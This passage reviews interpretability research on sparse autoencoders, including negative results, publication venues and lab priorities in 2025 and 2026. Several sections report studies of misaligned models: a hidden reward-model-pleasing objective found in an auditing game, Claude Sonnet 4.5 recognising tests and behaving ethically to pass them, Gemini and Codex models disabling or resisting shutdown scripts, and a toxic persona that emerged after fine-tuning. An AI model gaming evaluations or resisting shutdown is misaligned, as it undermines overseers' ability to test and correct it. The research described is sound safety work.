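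AxBench found a similar pattern a year and a half later. The 2023 results also bear on *Scaling Monosemanticity*, whose weak baseline used the same subtraction with only a handful of examples. A reader who knew the MATS post would have had good reason to ask for the same test with more data. The team had published its results where few people who later worked on SAEs noticed them, so this was not Rosenthal's file drawer problem, in which results go unpublished.

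### Forums, workshops and conferences

A researcher with a null result can choose between venues that differ a great deal in how much work they require.

| | Forum post | Workshop paper | Main conference paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Smith and colleagues | NetNeg, on network measurements | Kantamneni et al. |
| Length | Any | 2 or 6 pages | Full paper |
| Wait | None | About three weeks for a decision | About five months from preprint to conference |
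| Review | Comments after publication | Double-blind, before acceptance | Expert reviewers, before acceptance |
| Credit | Readers' votes, promotion by moderators | A short paper and a talk | A publication that counts towards jobs and funding |

The workshop in the table, ACM SIGCOMM's *ACM Workshop on Negative Results in Network Measurements (NetNeg)*, comes from another branch of computing. Its deadline was 20 May 2026, and decisions were due by 12 June. It also invited two-page abstracts about lessons from failed experiments, including ones still in progress.

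Forum posts need little polish, and the DeepMind post still contained two "TODO" notes for missing references and a mislabelled figure that a reader pointed out. But it also included results that few reviewers would accept as a paper, such as a series of changes to SAE training that made no clear difference. Knowing about these could save another team weeks of work.

LessWrong's moderators "curated" this post, which is how they promote selected posts on the forum. The moderator who chose it liked that it reported negative results and described a deeper change of mind in response to them. The moderator also thought the authors seemed "pretty well-calibrated about the extent of the update", but would have been keen to promote the post even without that.

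Reporting an experiment and a change of mind together also caused confusion. Marks objected to the conclusions drawn from the probing experiment. In their exchange, Nanda called it "kinda awkward" to present his overall judgement of SAEs alongside a study that was only one reason for it, though the more emotionally salient one. A conventional paper would have avoided the confusion by reporting only the experiment, but readers might then not have learned that the team had changed its plans.

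Schaeffer and colleagues argue against settling scientific disputes on forums, because no independent expert has to check a post and it may not stay online. An author with many followers can win an argument regardless of its merits, and researchers who don't use the site are left out. They add that when someone informally criticises a flawed paper, its authors can point to its peer review and dismiss the critique until people lose interest. This advantage mattered less than usual in the SAE debate, because much of the favourable work had also appeared on forums and company websites.

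Conferences are slower and reject most papers. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions (24.5%). Critical papers may have extra trouble with reviewers. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many reviewers don't care about the work being criticized and so see little value in the criticism, while a few are connected to that work and oppose the criticism. One researcher they cite chose the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which invites reproducibility studies, and still had to push back hard against indifferent reviewers.

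ICML accepted the best-known negative papers on SAEs, Kantamneni et al. and AxBench, in 2025. This shows that a null result on SAEs could earn ordinary academic credit, but it is weak evidence about how conferences treat such papers in general, since nobody outside the review process sees the rejected ones. In a forum post about their study, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they had come to see "a rigorous negative" as an important contribution.

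### Two circles of authors

The table lists six works that compared SAEs with existing methods or simpler units and found that the SAEs usually did worse. Names in bold appear more than once.

| Work | Authors | Affiliations |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and Geiger, September 2024 | Chaudhary, **Geiger** | Pr(Ai)²R Group |
| Farrell and colleagues, October 2024 | Farrell, Lau, **Conmy** | MATS, Google DeepMind |
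| Wu and colleagues (AxBench), January 2025 | Wu, Arora, **Geiger**, Potts and four others | Stanford, Pr(Ai)²R Group |
| Kantamneni et al., February 2025 | Kantamneni, Engels, **Rajamanoharan**, Tegmark, **Nanda** | MIT, MATS, Google DeepMind |
| Smith and colleagues, March 2025 | Smith, **Rajamanoharan**, **Conmy**, McDougall, Kramár, Lieberum, Shah, **Nanda** | Google DeepMind |
| Mueller and colleagues (MIB), April 2025 | Mueller, **Geiger** and 21 others | Mostly universities |

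Geiger co-wrote three of the six works, and members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team co-wrote the other three. None of the six has authors from both Geiger's circle and the DeepMind team.

Five of the six tests used SAEs from Gemma Scope, which the DeepMind team had trained. The other, by Chaudhary and Geiger, used older SAEs for GPT-2 small. If Gemma Scope has a peculiar weakness, it could have affected most of these results. Kantamneni and Mueller reduced that risk by also testing Llama SAEs from another group.

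The six results have overlapping authors, so they are weaker evidence than six independent results would be. People who work together tend to agree about which tasks matter and what makes a comparison fair. It is reassuring that the two groups reached similar conclusions despite their different interests. Geiger and his colleagues had developed methods that compete with SAEs, while the DeepMind team had spent years improving SAEs.

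### Did criticism from outside count?

Potts thinks criticisms from the two circles were received very differently. He says people treated interpretability and SAEs as the same thing from 23 May 2024, when Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, to 26 March 2025, when the DeepMind post came out. In his account, most negative evaluations had little effect during those ten months. Attitudes changed only when influential insiders began to criticise SAEs, and so abruptly that he considers the shift irrational.

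Some of the record supports Potts. The laboratories did not change course in 2024 after he and Casper complained. The DeepMind team also did not list Chaudhary and Geiger's study among the results that had changed its mind, even though two of the team's authors had cited it a month earlier in Kantamneni et al.

In early 2025, soon after researchers reported that SAEs could find seemingly interpretable latents in a model with random weights, a LessWrong user asked for a simple explanation of how much this should change their view of SAEs, in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* One person replied by citing Karvonen, Marks and other interpretability researchers, who had said on Twitter that the finding was valid but that the autointerp method partly explained it. This may well have been a sensible answer, but the person giving it relied on people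 who worked on SAEs to judge how serious a criticism of SAEs was.

Other evidence counts against Potts. LessWrong's moderators also curated Casper's critique, *EIS XIII*, in 2024. The moderator who curated it agreed that interpretability was not yet practically helpful, and thought this worth repeating "even if that's been said a lot". So when SAEs were most fashionable, readers of the forum where much SAE research appeared had already heard the complaint many times, and its moderators were helping to spread it.

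Having an insider as a co-author was not enough to get a result heeded either. Conmy of Google DeepMind co-wrote the unlearning study in October 2024, but his team did not announce a change of direction until five months later. The team also gave weight to outsiders' work, since Smith and colleagues cited AxBench and Apollo Research alongside studies by the team's own members.

The fairest comparison is between AxBench, by outside critics with rival methods, and Kantamneni et al., by MATS participants with two DeepMind co-authors. The papers came out within about a month of each other. Both used Gemma Scope and found that SAEs performed worse than simpler methods, and ICML accepted both. The DeepMind post cites them in the same sentence, so that team, at least, seems to have taken the outsiders' paper about as seriously as the other.

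Potts's claim is easier to defend if it is about the wider field. The DeepMind post prompted more public debate than any earlier study about whether people should keep working on SAEs, although its experiment, which had a nearly perfect baseline, was no stronger than the earlier ones. The post differed from those studies by announcing that a leading team would put less effort into SAEs. Only an insider could have announced this, because outsiders had no SAE programme to cut back.

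### Why opinion turned when it did

Steady evidence can produce a sudden change of course, so the change isn't necessarily the sign of irrationality that Potts takes it to be. Suppose a team thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that SAEs will prove useful, and each negative result is twice as likely if they won't as if they will. The first result lowers the odds to 2 to 1, the second to even and the third to 1 to 2. A team that changes course once the odds fall below even won't act until the third result, though it was no stronger than the first two. These numbers are invented, but Smith and colleagues described their reasoning in similar terms. They wrote that "no individual negative result is a strong update" but that the overall lack of successes concerned them. The calculation treats the results as independent, but they were only partly so, given the shared authors and SAEs.

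Timing was another reason people heeded the later studies. In 2024, critics of a negative result could reply that the SAEs were small or out of date. Chaudhary and Geiger had studied a 2019 model, and better designs were coming out every few months. In February 2025, Kantamneni et al. still thought it unclear whether SAEs were "just one result away from being differentially useful". But newer designs had not done significantly better in their tests, which made it harder to argue that the next one would solve the problem.

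The later experiments were also larger. Chaudhary and Geiger tested only two facts about cities, whereas AxBench covered hundreds of concepts and Kantamneni et al. more than a hundred datasets. A failure on one task is easier to dismiss as a poor choice of task than a failure across a hundred. Size may explain why AxBench and the probing study were taken more seriously than the 2024 work, but it can't explain why the DeepMind experiment, which was narrower than either, got so much attention.

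That attention makes more sense given the team's own stake in SAEs. Smith and colleagues wrote that they, like much of the field, had "invested a lot of our energy" in them. When such a team reports that its own tool has disappointed, readers don't need to worry that it is promoting a competitor. They could reasonably have that worry about the AxBench paper, which also introduced its authors' own method.

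Publication bias is another reason to listen to insiders. Outsiders see only the published successes and have to guess how many attempts failed, but a team that has worked on a method for years knows about its own failures, including the unpublished ones. When the DeepMind team said that good applications had been hard to find, it was reporting on its own unpublished results, which no benchmark could supply.

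Neither reason justifies ignoring outsiders who release their data and code. Wu and colleagues released theirs for AxBench, so a sceptical reader could check whether they had treated SAEs unfairly. Arad and colleagues later did roughly this and found a way to steer models much better with SAEs.

The same incentives can keep insiders quiet, since a team that publishes a negative result may damage the reputation of its earlier work. There is no way to know how many teams decided against publishing. The researchers who did publish had some protection. Farrell, Lau, Kantamneni and Engels were trainees whose careers did not yet depend on SAEs, and their senior co-authors could move to other interpretability research without changing jobs.

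### Proposals to reward negative results

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to create a separate track for critical work. Expert reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, constructive and aimed at an important claim, and would reject submissions that only complain about missing citations or minor details. Researchers whose paper is criticised would have a role in the review. The conference would also link each accepted critique to the original paper, much as journals do with corrections, so that readers of the original can find it.

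Schaeffer and his co-authors considered several objections to a special track for refutations. One is that conferences already accept some critiques, and NeurIPS even gave an award to a 2021 paper questioning years of reported progress in reinforcement learning. They reply that this is too rare to rely on. Another is that a special track might attract petty or hostile submissions, or publish refutations that are themselves wrong. As an example of a wrong refutation, they cite researchers who had attacked a defence against adversarial images, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. They propose strict reviewing to address both problems.

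As a precedent, they cite the Datasets and Benchmarks track, which NeurIPS set up because its ordinary reviewing gave people too little reason to work on datasets and benchmarks. NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 track for position papers. A separate track can be hard to get into. By NeurIPS's figures, the position paper track accepted 40 of the 496 papers it fully considered, or about 8%, a third of the main track's rate.

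No major machine learning conference appears to have adopted the proposal as written, but NeurIPS took two steps in that direction in 2026. One let authors label a main-track submission as a "Negative Results" paper. NeurIPS (2026) gave two older papers as examples of what it wanted. One proves that a risk score generally cannot satisfy several definitions of fairness at once. The other shows that the standard explanations of why models work on new data fail for neural networks. Both changed how people thought about a broad question, rather than simply reporting that a method lost to a baseline.

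NeurIPS tells reviewers that a paper reporting a negative result must explain the failure through deeper analysis, though it need not offer a remedy, and that the result must contradict a popular belief. Kantamneni et al. might have qualified in early 2025, when many people expected SAEs to do well, but most of the DeepMind team's snippets would not have. The rule also makes confirmations harder to publish, because once people have accepted that SAEs often lose to linear probes, a careful study finding the same thing on a new model is no longer surprising. The *Replications and Negative Results (RENE)* track at ICPC, a software engineering conference, is less strict. It invites researchers who have a working solution to write up their earlier failed attempts.

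The other step was to make the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) an official NeurIPS track. Joelle Pineau had started it in 2018 as an invitation to repeat published experiments. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announcement says that such studies do badly when reviewers look for novelty, and that failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations. According to the *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, NeurIPS is experimenting with the track, and papers must first be accepted by TMLR. Authors present their papers at the conference, but the papers do not become part of the NeurIPS proceedings.

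MLRC (2026) accepted 16 papers. One re-examines a 2025 study that used SAEs to interpret CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Another, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, critiques a method for choosing a language model's next word and won an Outstanding Paper Award. Schaeffer and his co-authors had released it as a sample of what their proposed track might publish.

Even this track would not have covered the most influential claims about SAEs. It accepts studies of papers published at leading conferences and journals from 2025 onwards, but *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the source of Golden Gate Claude, appeared on Anthropic's website in 2024. Schaeffer's proposal is also mainly about conference papers.

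## Laboratory priorities and research training (2025 to 2026)

Laboratories and mentors influence research before conferences judge the finished papers, by deciding which projects get staff, computing time and supervision. In 2025 and 2026, interpretability leaders at Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed what they expected of new work. One of them, Neel Nanda, was also training many of the people entering the field.

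### What applicants heard

Baseline comparisons appeared in early SAE project lists. Logan suggested finding latents for truth, deception and sycophancy and testing whether they generalise better than baselines in *Sparse Autoencoders*, a list of ideas written after four months of work on the method. Aidan Ewart, a co-author of the Cunningham paper, wrote part of the list. The comparison was one of many optional suggestions.

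In earlier MATS rounds, Nanda had mainly wanted SAE projects. In *Sparse Autoencoders*, a talk at a NeurIPS workshop, Nanda (2024) set out to assess how well SAEs worked and what their biggest problems were. On 6 February 2025, in *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About*, Nanda (2025) told applicants that he had become "comparatively less excited" about SAEs and thought they were unlikely to be a silver bullet.

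He was still willing to supervise SAE projects. He wanted people to measure basic flaws such as absorption, try to fix them, and test the assumptions behind the method, including whether superposition is real. He also wanted anyone trying to make SAEs practically useful, or to show that they are not, to compare them rigorously with baselines.

Another part of the list covered interpretability in general. Nanda wrote that it is often hard to tell whether abstract interpretability work is any good, so he wanted applicants to take a downstream task and try to beat methods from outside the field in a "fair(ish) fight". They didn't need to use SAEs, and he was happy with probes or steering vectors if they really helped.

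Applicants could therefore read both demands, for a practical task and for a comparison with simpler methods, seven weeks before the DeepMind team announced that it was cutting back on SAEs. The list also mentioned AxBench, which the Stanford group had published only in late January.

Nanda's preferences matter because of how he selects people. For the round that closed at the end of August 2025, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up. About 32 would join a five-week online programme ending in a two-week research sprint, and the eight or so with the best sprint projects would get 12 weeks of supervised research. By his account, a typical participant publishes at least one paper at a leading conference. Kantamneni and Engels had begun their probing study in such a sprint.

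DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced the next round, which was about the same size and closed on 23 December. On 1 December, while applications were open, Nanda's team at DeepMind published a long statement of its new approach to research, and he added a note about it to his guide for newcomers. He did not make any of this a formal rule, but applicants had a good reason to include a baseline in their 12 hours of work.

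### The auditing game

Anthropic was meanwhile trying SAEs on auditing, a task that seemed to suit them. In March 2025 Marks and colleagues published the results of an auditing game. They had trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of pleasing reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during training), even where the scoring was wrong. Four teams then tried to discover the objective. Three succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, adversarial prompting and searches of the training data. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed.

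SAEs had now helped with a downstream task that mattered for safety. But Marks acknowledged that semantic search was also a good way to do it. Semantic search converts an auditor's query and every training document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. If $q$ is the list for the query and $d$ the list for a document, the search ranks documents by

$$\frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

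which is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. An auditor who suspects a certain kind of objective can describe it and read whatever comes back, without training an SAE.

The setup made this easier. Google DeepMind's team noted that a small fraction of the training documents were obviously suspicious, so some winning solutions amounted to elaborate semantic search. The team admired the study but doubted that such solutions would work on a real hidden goal. Such a search doesn't help if the data contain nothing so explicit or the developer won't share them. Running the game without the training data would have better tested whether auditors need interpretability, and Anthropic ran a test like that in 2026.

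### Transcoders and attribution graphs

On 27 March 2025, the day after DeepMind published its negative results, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a different way of using sparse latents. An SAE learns to copy an activation, whereas a transcoder learns to imitate a step of the model's computation. It reads the input $x$ to a layer's feed-forward network, the part that processes each token separately, and predicts the output from a sparse code:

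$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx b + \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i$$

In the cross-layer version that Anthropic favoured, each latent can also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

When researchers put transcoders in place of the feed-forward networks and hold the model's attention fixed, they can calculate how much one latent contributes to another. If latent $s$ fires at strength $z_s$ and writes in direction $d_s$, and a later latent $t$ reads from direction $e_t$, the direct contribution is

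$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

If a latent fires at strength 4 and its direction has an overlap of 0.5 with a later latent's direction, it adds 2 to the later latent's input. An attribution graph shows the most important contributions as arrows leading from the prompt to the answer.

One graph traced how Claude named the capital of the state containing Dallas, passing through latents for Texas before reaching "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also measured how often the model with transcoders inserted predicted the same next token as the original. With their largest transcoder, the two agreed about half the time. The researchers compared their design with simpler transcoders and with neurons, and reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

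The Dallas experiment is a stronger test than a reconstruction score because the model could have given a different answer. But as in 2023, the main comparisons were between units of analysis, rather than with simpler methods for answering the same question about the model.

When DeepMind researchers discussed the work with Marks, Arthur Conmy called it exciting but still saw "a lot of ifs" before SAEs would be directly useful for safety. Rajamanoharan liked how the Anthropic team had pruned its enormous graphs and accepted some manual adjustment. He took this to mean that researchers were giving up on the idea that SAEs or transcoders reveal a model's true components. By December, Google DeepMind's team had found that transcoders and SAEs had similar strengths and weaknesses.

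### OpenAI's search for a misaligned persona

In June 2025, Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used SAEs to study a puzzling failure. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on data of this kind and measured how much each latent's average activation rose:

$$\Delta_i = \bar z_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

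They then steered the model with the latents whose activations had risen most. The one they associated with a "toxic persona" had the strongest effect on the bad behaviour. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

The team found the persona without setting out to look for one, which is how many defenders of SAEs recommend using them. Its main comparisons were between latents, and between the model before and after fine-tuning, so the finding did not depend on an SAE beating another method.

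That same month, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied the same failure in smaller open models without using SAEs for their main result. They subtracted the average activation on good answers from the average on bad ones, much as AxBench had done for ordinary concepts. Removing the resulting direction reduced the bad behaviour, even in models fine-tuned on different data. This simple method was enough once researchers knew what behaviour to look for, but the two groups used different models, so their results don't show which group's method is better.

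### Simple methods first

DeepMind's statement of 1 December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, presented the team's change of mind as advice for the whole field. DeepMind listed eight authors, including Engels, who had worked on the probing study as a MATS trainee a year earlier.

The team urged researchers to tie each project to a "proxy task", an objective task on a current model that shows whether the research is getting closer to a real goal. Despite the similar name, this is almost the opposite of a proxy metric such as reconstruction error. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the task might be to suppress that behaviour in one of today's models. Google DeepMind's test for a good proxy task is whether success would convince you that you had made progress. The team warned that a task can still mislead if people optimise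 for it too hard. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

The team cited its own SAE work as a cautionary example. It wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by measuring progress with curves of reconstruction error against sparsity. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it had learned little about whether SAEs could make activations interpretable. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error would make possible. The team said it had learned far more from probing and unlearning, and that without tasks like these it would have struggled to decide to cut back on SAEs.

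The team's second piece of advice was "method minimalism", which meant spending a few days on prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning before trying anything complicated. Researchers should develop a new method only if the standard ones seem insufficient, and then compare it with them. The team applied this advice even to problems chosen because they seemed to need interpretability, since that assumption might be wrong.

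Google DeepMind expected researchers who propose a method to compare it with baselines, but did not expect this of every project. Researchers who claim to understand a model mainly have to make a falsifiable prediction and test it, and the test should not rely only on interpretability's own concepts. The team gave the example of a steering vector made from prompts about testing. If the vector changes how often a model resorts to blackmail, that is stronger evidence than finding a latent that seems to represent awareness of being tested, judging by the texts that activate it most strongly.

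The post's leading example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on existing tests, but Lindsey's team found that the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. The researchers made a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

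AxBench did not include cases like this one, in which a model may be hiding something. Access to the model's internals helped, but SAEs did not beat the simple vector. The DeepMind team had expected SAEs to make this sort of steering easier. It also considered whether the vector contained ideas about misbehaviour and had itself caused the 8%, but thought this unlikely. One audit is limited evidence, and the team said its advice rested on lessons from many projects.

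In another of its examples, the simple method didn't use the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took precedence. When the prompt said that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted, so the explanation may not cover every model.

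The team also mentioned that Nguyen and colleagues had found that SAE-based classifiers seemed better at detecting personal information, although they were worse when tested only on English text.

### Gemma Scope 2

On 19 December, less than three weeks after its pragmatic post, DeepMind released a much larger collection of SAEs for the open Gemma 3 models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Gemma Scope 2* that they were responding to a surge of work that used SAEs to study models and trace their computations. The team that had done the most to lower expectations for SAEs was still the biggest supplier of them to outsiders.

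According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team had deprioritised fundamental research on tools such as sparse autoencoders but hoped others would find them useful. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of ten models, with up to 27 billion parameters, and includes transcoders for drawing attribution graphs.

The design reflects several earlier criticisms. The team used a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption, a problem that SAEBench had helped make a standard concern. It added a penalty to prevent latents from firing too often, an approach it had tried in its negative results post. The team had suspected in March that its old chat SAEs were poorly suited to conversations, and it now supplied a version finetuned for the chat model for each SAE trained on a base model.

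The recommended uses are narrower than those hoped for in 2024. They include finding latents connected to a behaviour, steering, tracing circuits, and interpreting directions already found with a supervised method, where the SAE helps explain a probe instead of competing with it. The team did not list building classifiers.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) illustrated the release with a model that talks like a pirate when a set of latents is turned on, similar to the earlier Golden Gate Claude. The team also planned to update the exercises in ARENA, a training course for AI safety engineers, to use the new SAEs. Newcomers would therefore keep learning to use SAEs, although Nanda advised them to try simpler methods first.

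### Anthropic's methods in 2026

Lindsey's team worked more loosely than DeepMind's. Google DeepMind described the five researchers as picking an interesting question or behaviour, trying many tools, and often using an objective task only at the end to check their findings. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when they wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. They wanted an honest measure of how the model behaved, so choosing a steering vector because it produced more blackmail would have biased the result. DeepMind's team thought this approach made sense for people with early access to new models and unusually good judgement, but did not expect it to suit many of its readers.

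Several of Anthropic's publications in 2026 nevertheless included direct comparisons. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the SAE's list of latents with ordinary text. One language model turns an activation $x$ into a written description, and another turns the description back into an activation $\hat{x}$. The researchers train both models together to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. Kantamneni had moved from testing SAE probes to building a possible successor to SAEs. Another co-author, Dan Mossing, had worked on OpenAI's persona study.

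The training goal is still reconstruction, as it was for SAEs in 2023, but the team tested the result in other ways. It measured whether the descriptions became more informative during training, and used independent methods to check what the descriptions had revealed in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. It also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than the baselines and could succeed without the model's training data. Without that data, an auditor cannot use the kind of search that worked so well in the 2025 game.

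A participant in the Anthropic Fellows Program, the company's research training programme, worked with an Anthropic researcher to test single neurons, the units that SAEs were supposed to improve on, as detectors and steering vectors (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). A neuron in a feed-forward network adds a fixed vector to the activation in proportion to how strongly it fires, so it can serve either purpose without extra training. The pair chose neurons by looking at the texts that made each one fire and at what it contributed to the output.

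The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. If these results hold more widely, neurons are an easy baseline for any new dictionary, because they are already part of the model.

Some work still compared new methods only with similar ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a "lens", a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Their version works mostly by discarding groups of activations that give poor readings. They reported that it revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses. This comparison helps researchers choose a lens, but it doesn't show whether a probe or asking the model directly would have worked as well.

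In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing aim of breaking models down completely and now gave more attention to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic's production monitors already included tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though Lindsey did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

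One of Lindsey's reasons affects the choice of baselines. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading the model's reasoning was one of DeepMind's recommended first steps, and it had largely settled the shutdown case. If this method becomes less reliable, tools that inspect activations may outperform baselines that would have beaten them in 2025. Rajamanoharan had already raised this possibility in his discussion with Marks as a reason to keep working on interpretability.

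### Leading or following

The laboratories seem to have followed other people's evidence. Google DeepMind's team credited Casper, Potts and Marks, among others, with making many of the same points first. Casper had asked for useful and competitive results 19 months earlier. Critics outside the laboratories had also published their first comparisons before Nanda's February 2025 list.

The argument that the laboratories made the standard binding is that a team leader can stop a project that lacks a baseline, while a critic can only ask for one. The DeepMind team aimed to find out within two weeks whether a new direction was working, and to drop it if it showed no promise.

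Nanda's trainees also worked in this way. In a MATS project that Google DeepMind held up as exemplary, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang began with training data in which every example contained a misleading cue. They had to stop a model from learning the cue without changing the data. Several methods failed before they found that they could remove the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. They kept the task much the same throughout and judged each method by whether it worked on that task.

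Not everyone accepted the new approach. Four days after DeepMind's post, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had led the work on TopK SAEs, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defended trying to understand models fully. A commenter on DeepMind's post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their discoveries, and feared that demanding a plan for impact would steer people away from important science. The DeepMind team conceded that this might be true of some breakthroughs and that its members disagreed about how much to devote to such work, but thought curiosity-driven research already attracted more people than its value justified.

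*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to the baselines themselves. Interpretability methods have overhead that methods using only inputs and outputs avoid, so if both compete on the same task, the research that survives may be what scored well rather than what produced understanding. The essay uses natural language autoencoders as an example, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the model that writes the description may invent things. This is a fair warning about a tool meant for monitoring, and it helps explain why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. It is a weaker argument against baselines, since an outside test can catch a convincing but invented explanation.

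The laboratories' influence also had limits. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, part of a survey of AI safety research in 2025, estimated that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers still worked on SAEs and related methods. It named Gao and Lindsey among them and listed DeepMind's negative results as one of the main critiques. Many of these researchers presumably knew the case against SAEs and carried on.

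## Audits and rebuttals of the new tests (2025 to 2026)

By early 2025 researchers had a shared benchmark for SAEs and several comparisons of SAEs with simpler methods. Some critics soon argued that an SAE could pass the benchmark's tests without having learned much, or that the scores were too noisy to rank SAEs. Others argued that the comparisons had made SAEs look worse than they are.

### Models with random weights

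In January 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which contain no learned concepts for an SAE to find. Yet in several settings these SAEs got average scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real models, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note in their survey. A forum user called this "dead salmon" news, alluding to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent brain activity in a dead fish.

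But a random network still produces different activations for different words. A latent that fires on the word "river" is easy to describe whether or not the model has learned anything about rivers, and autointerp only measures how well a description predicts firing. A high autointerp score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. Other metrics can provide better evidence. For example, the coverage score from the 2024 board-game study was far lower on an untrained chess model than on a trained one.

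### Partly frozen SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. They first checked whether good reconstruction means an SAE has found the right directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then gave four SAE designs 3,200 latents each and a target of 20 active at a time, so each could in principle recover all the directions.

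When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200) but still explained about 67% of the variance. In a second version, some directions were far more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in this version, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

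The 7–9% figure is less damning than it sounds because the frequencies varied so widely. The most common 8% of directions accounted for about 55% of all firings, so an SAE that learned only those would already explain much of the variance. That explanation doesn't apply to the equal-frequency result. The problem was hard, with 20 overlapping directions active at once in only 100 dimensions, but TopK's success shows that an SAE could solve it.

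Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so there the team compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random starting weights, so that training can adjust when a latent fires only through its threshold.
- The soft-frozen decoder may change each direction, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where it started.

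These results are for a BatchTopK SAE with 160 active latents per token, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Causal editing is the RAVEL test from SAEBench.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
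| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In their abstract, Korznikov and colleagues wrote that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 on autointerp, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But they took the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline in the table matches the trained SAE on every metric. Across all models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

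Some of the ties are also uninformative. The editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a handicapped SAE could hardly score much lower.

The frozen decoder is a weak control for probing and autointerp, because both depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines, and this baseline's encoder is trained. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent wrote in another latent's direction. Its probing and autointerp scores stayed the same, while its RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The frozen encoder is a fairer control for tests that depend only on the encoder. It did clearly worse than the trained SAE, with only about 30% of its latents scoring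 above 0.7 on autointerp.

The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of exactly 0.8 to its starting point $d_0$ has the form

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u$$

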